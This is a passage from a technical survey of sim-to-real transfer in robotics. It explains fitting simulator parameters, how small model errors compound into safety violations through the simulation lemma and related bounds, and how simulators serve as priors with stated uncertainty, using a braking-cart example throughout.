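A low loss does not mean that the parameters are right. Suppose the engineer adds a delay to the cart's simulator but measures only stopping distances from 1 m/s:

| Braking rate | Delay | Stop from 0.5 m/s | Stop from 1 m/s | Stop from 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m/s² (real cart) | 0.05 s | 6.7 cm | 21.7 cm | 76.7 cm |
| 2.3 m/s² | none | 5.4 cm | 21.7 cm | 86.7 cm |
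| 4.3 m/s² | 0.10 s | 7.9 cm | 21.7 cm | 66.7 cm |

All three rows fit the data perfectly, so the parameters are not *identifiable* from this experiment. If the engineer chooses the last row, the cart will start braking 10 cm too late at 2 m/s and hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s. More stops from 1 m/s would not help. A few from 0.5 m/s would, without the cart ever going fast near the wall, provided that the engineer can measure a difference of about 1 cm.

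Some ambiguities remain whatever the robot does. Position controllers in robot joints apply a torque of P · (target angle − angle) − D · speed, where P and D are adjustable gains. The joint then obeys

inertia · acceleration + damping · speed = P · (target angle − angle) − D · speed.

Doubling the inertia, the damping and both gains leaves the motion unchanged, although friction and torque limits, which this equation omits, would have to double too. PACE therefore treats the gains as known and fits only the other parameters. *X2Real* describes fitting only the gains instead, and also advises against fitting quantities together if their effects cannot be distinguished in the data.

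Other ambiguities depend on the motion. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, analyse a system with two unknowns, the response θ to a control input u and the damping φ:

x_next = x + θ·u − φ·v + noise,

where v is the speed. If the estimate of φ is off by Δφ, the best-fitting θ is off, on average, by

Δφ · Σuv / Σu².

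Under a steady push, u and v keep the same sign and Σuv is large, so an error in one parameter causes an error in the other. Σuv stays small if the system alternates between pushing hard at low speed and coasting at high speed. In a simulated test, fitting to either kind of motion gave a loss close to the noise level, but only the fit to the alternating motion recovered the right parameters. The model fitted to the steady push was much worse at predicting new motion.

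For robots with dozens of parameters, nobody can design such motions by hand. Shin and colleagues use the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the recorded motion would react to a change in each parameter. From the information about θ, they subtract the part that a change in the other parameters could imitate. In the example above, what remains is proportional to

Σu² − (Σuv)² / Σv².

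This is zero when u is proportional to v. Their algorithm divides a ten-second motion into five segments and looks for commands that make each parameter stand out in at least one segment.

The first test used a simulated Go2 that differed from the model in 50 parameters. Policies trained on the unfitted model fell in 22% of runs. Fitting the model to data from ordinary walking commands reduced this to 2.6%, and using the designed commands instead reduced it to 0.7%, so most of the benefit came from fitting the model at all rather than from the choice of commands.

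On a real humanoid, the Booster K1, the gains were far smaller. Fitting 60 parameters to the designed motion reduced the prediction error on new recordings by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% when fitting to motion from ordinary commands, and brought only limited improvement in control. Shin and colleagues suspect that the onboard sensors did not provide enough information to identify the mass and inertia of the robot's body. Another likely reason is that the simulated target obeyed the same equations as the model and differed only in its parameters, so fitting could in principle remove the whole gap. A real robot may have effects that the model omits, and some of the remaining error may be sensor noise.

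### Keeping a range instead of one value

If the data don't distinguish between several sets of parameters, the engineer can keep them all and use domain randomization, with ranges based on the data. Guessing the ranges can hurt performance. When Sobanbabu and colleagues simply widened them for the Go2, the robot's forward-jump error rose by 75%, although it got better at holding a commanded tilt.

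The best-known early method for adjusting the range is SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues introduced in 2019. It trains a policy across a distribution of simulators, runs the policy on the real robot, shifts the distribution so that simulated runs look more like the real ones, and repeats. In the experiments, robot arms learned to swing a peg into a hole and to open a drawer.

SimOpt has two weaknesses for safety. The first policies run on the robot when the distribution of simulation parameters is least accurate. The final distribution contains parameters that reproduce the recorded runs, but it may not cover the robot's behaviour in other conditions. For example, a distribution centred tightly on the last row of the table above would pass every test at 1 m/s, even if it were wrong at other speeds.

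### Learning the effects that have no equation

A neural network can replace the part of a robot model that engineers cannot write as equations. In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal's drives, whose springs, gears and control software are hard to model separately. They recorded joint motion and torque, trained an *actuator network* to predict torque from recent position errors and speeds, and used the network in the simulator in place of the ideal motor. The network accounts for friction, delay and elasticity without a separate model of each, at least for motions similar to the recorded ones.

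Bjelonic and colleagues compared PACE with a newer version of this network from ANYmal's manufacturer. With the legs in the air, PACE followed the real motion more closely, while the network left an offset of about 5° at one joint. On the ground, policies trained with either model performed alike, walking at about 0.85 m/s when commanded to walk at 1 m/s. A policy trained without any actuator model lost its balance after about three seconds, and a crane had to catch the robot. PACE needed about 20 seconds of data from ordinary joint sensors, while the 2019 network needed about four minutes of data collected with torque sensors.

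ASAP learns a correction to the action instead of the torque. Gao and colleagues first run a policy on the robot and record its states and actions. They then train a second network, the *delta action model*, to change the recorded actions so that the simulator ends up in the recorded next state:

corrected next state = simulator(state, action + Δ(state, action))

If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ learns to reduce the commands. The team then freezes Δ, continues training the policy in the corrected simulator, and runs the policy on the robot without Δ.

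In the test between simulators, this reduced the error on one-second motions from 81 to 38 mm, while fitting masses, the centre of mass and controller gains reduced it only to 78 mm. The difference suggests that parameter fitting misses most of the gap, but the comparison is a little unfair because the fit picked from a limited set of values and did not include delay, joint friction or any contact parameter.

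Correcting the action is also limited, because the simulated robot can still make only the motions that some command would produce. A foot that slips on a wet floor may move in a way that no joint command can reproduce in a simulator with a dry floor.

### How much error remains

The studies measure different things, so the figures below cannot rank the methods. They do show how large the improvements on real robots are.

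| Study | Robot and real data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjelonic and colleagues (PACE) | ANYmal, 20 s in the air | walking at a commanded 1 m/s | lost balance after about 3 s | 0.85 m/s |
| Sobanbabu and colleagues | Go2 with a 4.7 kg load, two rounds of runs | error in predicted body position (relative) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sobanbabu and colleagues | same | forward jump error (relative) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
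| Gao and colleagues (ASAP) | Unitree G1 humanoid, 100 motion clips | tracking error, kick | 61 mm | 50 mm |
| Gao and colleagues (ASAP) | same | tracking error, motion not in the data | 159 mm | 112 mm |
| Shin and colleagues | Booster K1, joint and motion sensors | prediction error on new recordings | 2.29 | 1.96 |

In the studies that report a numerical error, fitting or learning removed between 14% and 52% of it. That is enough to make a policy work much better, and for walking, the improvement can determine whether the robot stays upright. But it does not supply the bound u, because the figures are averages over particular motions, and a fit can halve the average error while leaving the largest error unchanged.

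PACE's results also show that how much the remaining error matters depends on the task. Its simulator was accurate enough to train a walking policy without randomizing the robot's own dynamics. At running speed, the same approach encountered the battery limit, which had no effect at 1 m/s.

### The risk of collecting the data

System identification is risky exploration, because the robot has to make informative movements before its model is accurate. Two G1 humanoids broke while Gao and colleagues were collecting data for ASAP, even though the team had chosen the five recorded motions partly for safety. The fast motions overheated the joint motors. Correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 motion clips, so after the failures the team used 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose linkage is especially hard to model.

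Hanging the robot up, as in PACE, keeps it from falling. Bjelonic and colleagues also moved the legs symmetrically to cancel the forces on the body, kept them from touching each other, and limited the frequency of the movements to protect the motors. They tried abrupt, random joint movements only on the smallest robot, which weighs 4 kg, because they could wear out the larger robots' gears. Even so, a lever broke on the test bench in a trial with a heavy load and stiff control.

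Motions on the ground need a different precaution. Sobanbabu and colleagues point out that a policy trained purely to produce informative data may behave erratically on a legged robot, so they keep an existing walking policy and optimise only the commands it receives, such as speed and gait. Shin and colleagues do the same. The walking policy can still balance the robot, and the commands stay within the range the policy was trained on.

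This limits the risk but does not remove it. On the Go2, the optimised commands made the robot move faster and use more high-torque gaits such as pronking, in which it jumps with all four feet at once. This is unsurprising, because a motor's torque limit only affects the robot's motion when the motor is near that limit. Sobanbabu and colleagues did not use optimised commands on their humanoid, citing its complexity and safety-critical dynamics as obstacles. Neither team's objective for choosing commands includes a safety penalty. Both teams optimise the commands in a simulator that still has the errors they want to measure, so a safe run in simulation is weak evidence that the real run will be safe.

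A gradual approach reduces this problem. Sobanbabu and colleagues first fit the simulator to ordinary motions, then use the improved simulator to design more demanding ones. The cart's engineer could do the same by starting at 0.5 m/s, fitting the simulated brakes and delay, and raising the speed only when the cart would still have room to stop given the remaining uncertainty. For a legged robot, the gentlest way to start is with the robot suspended in the air, but errors in the simulated ground contact won't show up until its feet carry weight.

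## How does a small model error become a safety violation?

Every fitted simulator retains some error, which affects its prediction at every time step. With a control step of 0.01 s, the braking cart's simulator underestimates the cart's speed by 0.04 m/s per step during the brake delay and by 0.01 m/s per step afterwards. These errors are small, but they all have the same sign, so they add up. About 0.3 s after the brake command, the real cart is 0.45 m/s faster than the simulated one and 8 cm ahead of it. The simulated cart is then still 8 cm from the wall, so the real cart has reached it.

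### How errors accumulate

Suppose a simulator is wrong by 1 mm in each step. Every step carries the old error forward and adds a new millimetre:

next error ≤ K · current error + 1 mm

K is the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. After n steps, the error is at most 1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹ millimetres.

| Effect of one step on a difference | K | Error after 100 steps |
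|---|---|---|
| shrinks it by 5% | 0.95 | 20 mm |
| preserves it | 1 | 100 mm |
| amplifies it by 5% | 1.05 | 2.6 m |

A controller that pulls a joint towards a target angle shrinks differences in the joint's angle. A difference in a coasting cart's position stays the same. A small tilt of a weight balanced on a 1 m pole grows by about 3% every 0.01 s if nothing corrects it.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the multi-step prediction error for a fixed sequence of actions, using the one-step error and the Lipschitz constant K. Under fixed actions, small differences in the tilt of an upright pole grow, but a policy that measures the tilt and responds to it can make them shrink, so on a robot K depends on the policy as well as the machine.

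Whether a model error of a given distance violates safety depends on the robot's surroundings. An error of 2.6 m may do no harm in an empty hall, while an error of 20 mm is too large for a robot that passes 10 mm from a wall. To judge safety, the engineer therefore needs a bound on the safety cost.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh introduced the standard bound, the *simulation lemma*, in 2002. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a version for safety costs:

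real cost ≤ simulated cost + c_max/(1−γ) · (ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1−γ))

Both costs are expected totals for the same policy, and the rule that assigns costs to states and actions is the same in both worlds. The other symbols are:

- c_max is the largest possible cost of one step.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. A cost t steps ahead counts only γᵗ times its value, so the total is at most c_max/(1−γ). The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that matter.
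- ε₀ is the difference between the real and simulated distributions of starting states.
- ε_T is the difference between the real and simulated distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Earlier steps have more weight in this average.

Both differences are *total variation* distances, meaning the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

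The proof changes a real run into a simulated one, one step at a time:

1. Let V(s) be the expected future cost on the real robot from state s. It lies between 0 and M = c_max/(1−γ).
2. If two distributions of states have total variation ε, the average of V differs between them by at most M·ε. For the starting states, this gives M·ε₀.
3. Consider a run that follows the simulator for t steps and the real robot after that. Making the switch one step later replaces a single real transition with a simulated one. By the rule in step 2, this changes the expected cost by at most γᵗ⁺¹·M times the average total variation at that step.
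4. Moving the switch later and later eventually makes the whole run simulated. The changes add up to at most M·γ·ε_T/(1−γ).

A longer effective horizon therefore raises the potential cost in two ways. A wrong transition can occur at any step, and each one can incur the maximum cost for the rest of the run. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the resulting growth as quadratic in the effective horizon.

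With c_max = 1, identical starting states, and ε_T = 0.01, the lemma allows the real cost to exceed the simulated cost by up to 0.9 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9. An engineer could compensate by training with a budget that is 0.9 lower. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, which makes it almost uninformative. This γ gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which is only one second for the cart.

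*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains that part of this allowance comes from double counting. The usual proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions, which shrinks by at most 1% of its current size at each step. The last column below uses their bound, which requires the error to be at most 0.01 in every state.

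| γ | Largest possible cost | Extra cost allowed by the simulation lemma | Extra cost allowed by Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The bound in the last column is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that attains it exactly. A safety version of their example is a robot that stays upright forever in simulation but, in reality, has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up again. If lying on the floor costs 1 per step, the expected discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 0 in simulation and 49.7 on the real robot. The real robot has a 63% chance of falling within 100 steps.

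### Why the distance measure matters

If a simulator predicts that a gripper will always stop at 500 mm and the real gripper always stops at 501 mm, the two outcome distributions do not overlap. Their total variation distance is therefore 1, the same as it would be for a much larger error. With ε_T = 1 and γ = 0.9, the lemma's upper bound on the extra cost is 90, although the maximum possible cost is 10.

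Random noise makes the distributions overlap. If both positions vary with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the total variation falls to 0.38, and it reaches 0.01 only when the standard deviation is 40 mm. A more precise robot therefore gets a worse bound from the same 1 mm error.

The Wasserstein distance, the shift needed to turn one distribution into the other, is 1 mm for the gripper with or without the noise. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use it to prove a different cost bound. For a single simulator it is

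real cost ≤ simulated cost + γ·L_C/(1−γ) · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and simulated next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. (The published lemma also averages over a set of randomized simulators.) L_C is the Lipschitz constant of V, which means that moving the robot by a distance x changes its expected future cost by at most L_C·x. The proof is the same as before, except that a wrong transition now changes the expected cost by at most L_C·W instead of M times the total variation.

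The accumulation factor K helps to determine L_C. If the cost of one step changes by at most ℓ per metre and the robot under its policy stretches differences by at most K per step, then L_C is at most ℓ/(1 − γK), provided that γK is below 1. Suppose the cost rises evenly from 0 at 10 cm from a wall to 1 at the wall, so that ℓ = 10 per metre. For a 1 mm error and γ = 0.99, the results are:

| K | Bound on L_C, per metre | Extra cost allowed, out of 100 |
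|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 168 | 17 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 1.05 | none | no limit |

The improvement over total variation is large only when the robot shrinks differences.

L_C is hard to know because V describes the real robot. As et al. call the constant "unknown a priori" and say that estimating it requires data from the real system. It also changes with the policy, so a value measured for a cautious policy may be too low for a faster one produced by further training. Their proof assumes a single constant that holds for every policy, on the real robot and in all the simulators.

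Some costs have no such constant. If touching the wall costs 1 and stopping just short of it costs 0, the expected cost for a cart without noise jumps from 0 to 1 over an arbitrarily small distance. Noise smooths the jump. If the stopping point varies with a standard deviation of 1 cm, shifting the cart by 1 mm changes the chance of a collision by up to 4 percentage points, so L_C is about 40 per metre. With a 1 mm error per step and γ = 0.99, the bound on the extra cost is then 4, which is more than the cost of a guaranteed collision.

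### Which errors matter

Both bounds simplify an exact equation. When the real and simulated runs start alike,

real cost − simulated cost = γ/(1−γ) · average of δ(s, a)

where δ is the expected V after the real step minus the expected V after the simulated step. As in the lemma, the average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. An error in a state that the policy never reaches has no effect. An error far from any danger has little effect, because V hardly changes there. Errors that make the simulator too pessimistic even offset those that make it too optimistic, although the bounds ignore the sign.

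High average prediction accuracy therefore does not guarantee safety. Suppose the cart rolls across a hall for 9.7 s before braking, and the simulator predicts the rolling perfectly. Over the 1,000 steps up to the collision, the predicted speed is off by less than half a millimetre per second on average, or about 0.02% of the cart's speed. The cart still hits the wall because all of the error occurs in the last 30 steps, while the cart is braking. A simulator that was wrong about rolling friction could have a larger average error and cause no accident.

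The average also depends on which policy collected the test data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents a second version of the simulation lemma that uses the error on recorded data and adds a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data. A simulator that predicts slow walking well may therefore be inaccurate for a policy that runs.

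As and colleagues also show that an arbitrarily small error can break a budget. In their example, a robot chooses once between a bold and a cautious action. It then ends up for good either in a state that earns 1 and costs 1 at every step, or in a state that does neither. With an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the numbers are:

| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance on the real robot | Simulated cost | Real cost |
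|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.51 | 0.52 | 50.49 | 51.48 |
| Cautious | 0.50 | 0.51 | 49.50 | 50.49 |

The budget is 50.49. Training picks the bold action, which earns more and just meets the budget in simulation, but the real robot exceeds the budget. Domain randomization would not help, because all the simulators in the example share the same error.

The excess is only 0.99, exactly the amount given by the simulation lemma. The simulator is wrong only about the first transition, which has a weight of 1 − γ = 0.01 in the average, so ε_T is 0.0001 and the allowance is 0.99. If the engineer lowered the simulated budget by 0.99, training would choose the cautious action, which is safe on the real robot. Using the worst error in any state, 0.01, would raise the allowance to 99 and rule out every action. The lemma can therefore be useful when the engineer knows that errors are confined to a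 few steps, but knowing this requires evidence from the real robot.

### Structure that tightens the bounds

A shorter horizon helps, but it leaves out accidents that happen after it ends. It is better to show that errors die out. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) does this for robots in which one part drives another without being affected by it. For example, a drone's tilt determines its sideways acceleration, but its position doesn't affect its tilt.

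They train a policy on a simple model in which the drone takes on any commanded tilt at once. On the full drone, a separate controller turns the body towards the commanded tilt, so the actual tilt lags behind by a tracking error e. They assume that

next e ≤ α · current e + β · change in the command, with α below 1.

This is the recursion for the 1 mm errors again, with K = α, but a new error enters only when the command changes. Let δ now be the limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in the simple model, which also limits the chance of ever leaving the safe set there. The full drone then stays in the safe set for the whole run with probability at least

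1 − δ − L·(e₀ + β·D)/(1−α)

Here e₀ is the initial tracking error and D is the total expected change in the command over the run. L is the largest change in the total variation of the next position and velocity per unit of tilt.

Without this structure, the proof would have to add up the one-step errors, and a constant total variation of 0.01 per step would reach 1 after 100 steps, leaving no guarantee. The cascade bound does not depend directly on the length of the run. Once the drone hovers with a constant command, D stops growing, so more time does not weaken the guarantee. If the drone keeps manoeuvring, each turn weakens the guarantee further.

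Even so, the bound can be too weak to be useful. Suppose the drone's speed has random noise of 0.1 m/s per step, with a control step of 0.05 s. L is then about 2 per radian. Suppose also that the controller closes half the gap in each step (α = 0.5, β = 1), and that the drone tilts forward by 0.2 rad, tilts back by the same amount to brake, and then levels out. The command changes by 0.8 rad in total, and the last term of the bound is 3.2, so the guaranteed probability is below zero. For that term to be at most 0.05, the command could change by a total of only 0.7° during the entire flight.

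The theorem also assumes that the simple model is exactly right whenever the tilt is right, so it covers a slow response but not a wrong mass, weak motors or wind. For the braking cart, this kind of analysis could address the brakes' delay but not the error in their braking rate.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, with a goal on the edge of the safe region. They varied the speed and damping of the tilt controller and flew the drone from 100 starting conditions with each setting. The drone left the safe region only with slow, poorly damped controllers, which also had the largest tracking errors.

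This supports the link between tracking and safety, but it does not test the numerical bound. The drone's equations contain no noise, so any two different tilts, however similar, give next-state distributions with a total variation distance of 1. No finite L therefore exists. The training constraint also limited only the average cost per step, which is weaker than the theorem's limit on the total cost.

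For a robot as simple as the cart, the engineer can avoid these bounds by using the worst-case stopping distance, which needs no discount factor or Lipschitz constant. For more complex robots, the bounds are mostly useful for designing algorithms. SPiDR replaces the unknown product of L_C and W with a penalty that the engineer tunes. Tangri and Calliess base their safety guarantee on real data and use the lemma only to analyse how much data is needed when the simulator is poor.

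## How does a simulator become a prior with stated uncertainty?

For the braking cart at 2 m/s, the simulator predicts a stopping distance of 0.50 m, but its output doesn't show whether the real distance is more likely to be 0.51 m or 0.80 m. A prior model also needs the bound u on the prediction's error. One way to get this bound is to treat the simulator's error as an unknown function and put a probability distribution on it. Another is to put a distribution on the simulator's parameters. The most recent methods do both and train neural networks on the result.

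### A Gaussian process around the simulator

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. Its values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. To specify one, the engineer needs a mean function, which is the guess before any data, and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which is the covariance between the values at inputs x and x′. In a dynamics model, each input is a state together with an action. A common kernel is

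k(x, x′) = G² · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2λ²)).

G is the typical size of the gap between the mean function and the truth. The length scale λ sets how far apart two inputs must be for their gaps to be nearly unrelated.

Let the mean function be the simulator's prediction μ₀. Once the robot has recorded results y at inputs X, the prediction at a new input x and its variance are

μ(x) = μ₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_w²·I)⁻¹ (y − μ₀(X))

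σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_w²·I)⁻¹ k(x)

K is the matrix of kernel values between the recorded inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and those inputs, σ_w² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The last bracket in the first formula is the simulator's error on the recorded data. The formula adds this error to the simulator's prediction, with more weight the closer x is to the data. Far from any data, k(x) is almost zero, so the prediction is close to the simulator's and the standard deviation σ(x) is close to G.

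The cart's stopping distance as a function of speed makes a one-dimensional example. Suppose the engineer has one exact measurement, 21.7 cm from 1 m/s, where the simulator is 9.2 cm too short. With G = 10 cm and λ = 0.5 m/s, the formulas reduce to

μ(v) = μ₀(v) + ρ · 9.2 cm and σ(v) = G · √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ = exp(−(v − 1)² / (2λ²)) is 1 at the measured speed and falls towards 0 away from it.

| Speed | ρ | Simulator | Gaussian process | Real cart |
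|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 | 12.5 cm | 21.7 ± 0 cm | 21.7 cm |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.61 | 28.1 cm | 33.7 ± 8.0 cm | 45.0 cm |
| 2 m/s | 0.14 | 50.0 cm | 51.2 ± 9.9 cm | 76.7 cm |
| 3 m/s | 0.0003 | 112.5 cm | 112.5 ± 10.0 cm | 165.0 cm |

At 3 m/s, the measurement no longer has any influence. The real distance is 2.6 standard deviations above the prediction at 2 m/s and 5.3 above it at 3 m/s, so a band with a safety multiplier β of 3 would contain the real distance at 2 m/s but not at 3 m/s. The band fails at 3 m/s because this kernel sets the same typical gap size for every speed, while the simulator's error grows with speed.

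The variance formula contains neither y nor μ₀, so replacing a good simulator with a bad one would change the predictions but not the error band, as long as G and λ stayed fixed. Engineers therefore usually fit G and λ as well, choosing the values that make the recorded errors most probable. For the cart, this gives G = 9.2 cm, the size of the only error in the data, and leaves λ undetermined. Before the first real measurement, σ equals G everywhere and the bound u is β·G, so the bound is only as reliable as the engineer's guess for G.

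### From PILCO to a damaged hexapod

The PILCO algorithm of Deisenroth and colleagues uses a Gaussian process whose default prediction is that nothing changes. *Efficient reinforcement learning for robots using informative simulated priors* (Cutler and How, 2015) replaces this default, the prior mean, with the mean of a Bayesian model fitted to simulated data. The method needs only the simulator's outputs, so the simulator can be a black box.

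They report that PILCO then converged faster and performed better, because the prior directed the search towards states the robot had not yet visited. This saves trials, but it is also a risk for safe exploration, because only the simulator supports the predictions in those states.

Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Using Parameterized Black-Box Priors to Scale Up Model-Based Policy Search for Robotics*, call this method "PILCO with priors". They point out that it gives the reported speed-up only if PILCO can first solve the task in the simulator. Their own work builds on Black-DROPS, an algorithm that estimates a policy's reward from random runs through the model, where PILCO uses a closed-form approximation. In "Black-DROPS with priors", the simulator itself is the mean function and stays fixed. A further version, GP-MI, adjusts the simulator too:

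next state = state + simulator(state, action; φ) + residual(state, action) + noise

Here φ stands for adjustable parameters such as masses, and the *residual model* is a Gaussian process with mean zero. For each candidate φ, the algorithm fits the kernel settings and calculates how probable the recorded data are. An outer search then looks for the φ that makes the data most probable. The residual stays small if some φ explains the data well, and otherwise it accounts for what the simulator cannot reproduce.

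A simulated test on a two-link arm with a motor only at its inner joint shows why it is useful both to fit the simulator's parameters and to learn a residual. The arm had to swing up and balance, and the team gave the algorithms four wrong simulators, with 30 runs for each pairing of algorithm and simulator. Fitting the parameters without a residual worked well when the wrong parameters were adjustable. It worked badly when the simulator also lacked joint friction, which no adjustable parameter could replace. A fixed simulator with a residual did well when the simulator was roughly right, but less well when the simulator's outer link was half the correct length. GP-MI solved the task with all four simulators. Without a simulator, neither PILCO nor Black-DROPS solved it within 65 seconds of motion.

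The hardware test used a six-legged robot with one rear leg removed. Its state has 48 dimensions and its actions have 18. The simulator assumed motors with unlimited torque, and φ had seven values, one for the intact robot and one for each missing leg. In five repetitions, the robot learned to walk effectively after 16 to 30 seconds of motion. By the eighth four-second episode, it reached 0.21 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for IT&E, a method that picks gaits from a library computed in advance. On the intact robot, GP-MI reached about 0.22 m/s in under 30 seconds.

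Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret also observed that GP-MI always tried safer gaits than IT&E, which too often made the robot fall. This is weak evidence, because they do not count the falls and the method has no safety constraint. The damage was also one of the seven options. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues point out in *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) that an algorithm that needs fewer trials because it starts with more knowledge is not necessarily more data-efficient, since it solves a different problem.

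Long predictions crashed the simulator a few times in the hexapod experiments. The corrected model's output becomes the simulator's next input, and a state that is possible for the real robot may be impossible in the simulator, for example because a foot lies below the simulated floor.

### A distribution over the simulator's parameters

An engineer who trusts the simulator's equations but not its parameters θ can apply Bayes' rule:

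p(θ | real data) ∝ p(real data | θ) · p(θ)

The prior p(θ) might allow any braking rate from 3 to 5 m/s². The *posterior* gives more probability to the rates that reproduce the recorded stops. Its spread represents uncertainty about the parameters, assuming that some θ makes the simulator correct.

The difficulty lies in the factor p(real data | θ). A simulator produces a motion from given parameters, but usually not the probability of a given motion. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, avoid calculating it. They draw many parameter values from a distribution p̃(θ), simulate a run with each, and summarise every run by a few statistics x. They then train a model q(θ | x) to predict the parameters from the statistics, in the form of a mixture of normal distributions. Finally, they insert the statistics of the real run:

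p(θ | x_real) ∝ p(θ) / p̃(θ) · q(θ | x_real)

The fraction corrects for any difference between the prior and the distribution used for training. A mixture can have several peaks, so it can represent different parameter values that fit equally well. For a pole balanced on a cart, BayesSim used 1,000 simulated runs and ten "real" ones, and the posterior included both a long, light pole and a short, heavy one.

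In this study, however, the "real" runs came from the same simulator with the true parameters, so the assumption behind the posterior was guaranteed to hold. The posterior was useful mainly when the robot could not correct its mistakes. In a task where a robot arm gets one chance to slide a puck to a target, training on the full prior range of friction did very poorly, while training on the posterior did much better at friction values near the true one. When the arm could keep pushing the object, training on the full range worked well.

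Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, fit a distribution to real recordings in a different way:

1. Draw a set of parameter vectors from the current distribution.
2. Put the simulator into a recorded real state and apply the recorded actions, once with each parameter vector.
3. Calculate the mean m and covariance C of the simulated next states, and add a small constant ε to the variances in C.
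4. Score the real next state s by its log-probability under a normal distribution, −½ · [log det C + (s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)], and add up the scores over the recording.
5. Change the means and variances of the parameters to raise the total score, and repeat.

The width of this distribution measures how much the parameters would have to vary from step to step to explain the recording, not how little is known about them. If a single set of parameters reproduces the whole recording, the width shrinks to nearly zero, even if the recording is short. The constant ε sets how much of the mismatch counts as sensor noise. With ε = 0, the method explains all of the mismatch by varying the parameters, and with a large ε, it returns nearly a single value.

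A distribution over simulator parameters can be good for training and still be useless as an error bound, as a hardware test shows. A person guided a robot arm for about 13 seconds as it pushed a box weighted on one side. From this recording, DROPO estimated the mass of the box at 1.065 kg with a standard deviation of 0.13 g. DROID, an earlier method that minimises squared error, estimated 0.826 kg from the same recording with an even smaller spread. The two estimates differ by 239 g, so at least one of the spreads is far too small. DROPO also put the centre of mass at the edge of its search range. Yet its policies pushed the real box to within 2 cm of the target in the best cases and did better than those of the other methods.

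Tiboni and colleagues also tried BayesSim on the box, adapting it because the original method requires knowledge of the policy that collected the data. One version placed the centre of mass more than 20 cm from the middle in each direction, far outside the box. They suspect that the network, trained only on simulated pushes, did not generalise to a real one. The posterior was at least very wide, with a standard deviation of over 50 cm.

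### Neural networks with a simulator as prior

Gaussian processes become slow and need a lot of data when the state has many dimensions. Neural networks handle large datasets better, but a single network gives no error band. A *Bayesian neural network* is a distribution over networks. In practice, researchers approximate it by training several networks and using the spread of their predictions as σ. The usual prior for such networks is a normal distribution over their weights, which contains no information about how cars or robot arms move.

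Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*, put the prior on the function that the network computes:

prior function(x) = simulator(x; φ) + residual(x)

The method draws the parameters φ from a plausible range and the residual from a Gaussian process with mean zero. To train the networks, it picks random states and actions, runs the simulator on them with many values of φ, and adds a random residual to each result. It then calculates the mean and covariance of these samples. Each update moves the networks towards the recorded real transitions and towards functions that are probable under the samples. A repulsion term keeps the networks from all becoming the same.

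An uncertain simulator improves on a fixed one with a residual because a measurement can affect predictions for very different conditions through the physics. Suppose doubt about the brakes makes the cart's simulated stopping distance uncertain by 3 cm at 1 m/s. Stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so the same doubt makes it uncertain by 12 cm at 2 m/s. With the residual from before (G = 10 cm), the measurement at 1 m/s changes the prediction at 2 m/s to 54 ± 15 cm, compared with 51 ± 10 cm when the simulator was fixed. The real distance of 77 cm is now 1.5 standard deviations from the prediction instead of 2.6.

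The hardware test used a radio-controlled car that had to turn by 180° and park about 2 m away, a manoeuvre that usually makes it drift. The simulator in the prior was a *bicycle model*, a simple description of steering that ignores tyre slip and so cannot represent drifting. Each episode had 100 steps, at 30 steps per second. Learning took about half as many episodes with the simulator in the prior as with the same kind of network without it. With the simulator, the car drove close to the target in the first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth. Without it, the car did not move in the first episode and was driving away from the target in the tenth.

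In *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*, Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) extend the method under the name SIMPEL and also train policies on previously recorded driving data. On the real car, a version with a more detailed simulator in its prior matched a network that had no simulator in its prior but was trained on five times as much data.

The residual's contribution is less clear. Treven and colleagues compared priors with and without it on four simulated systems: a pendulum, a greenhouse, a model of gene expression and a race car. Leaving it out hurt only on the pendulum, where the simpler simulator lacked friction and air resistance, and the difference appeared once there was plenty of data. On the other three systems, varying the parameters made up for the missing effects. But the 2024 study had found the residual important for the simulated race car too.

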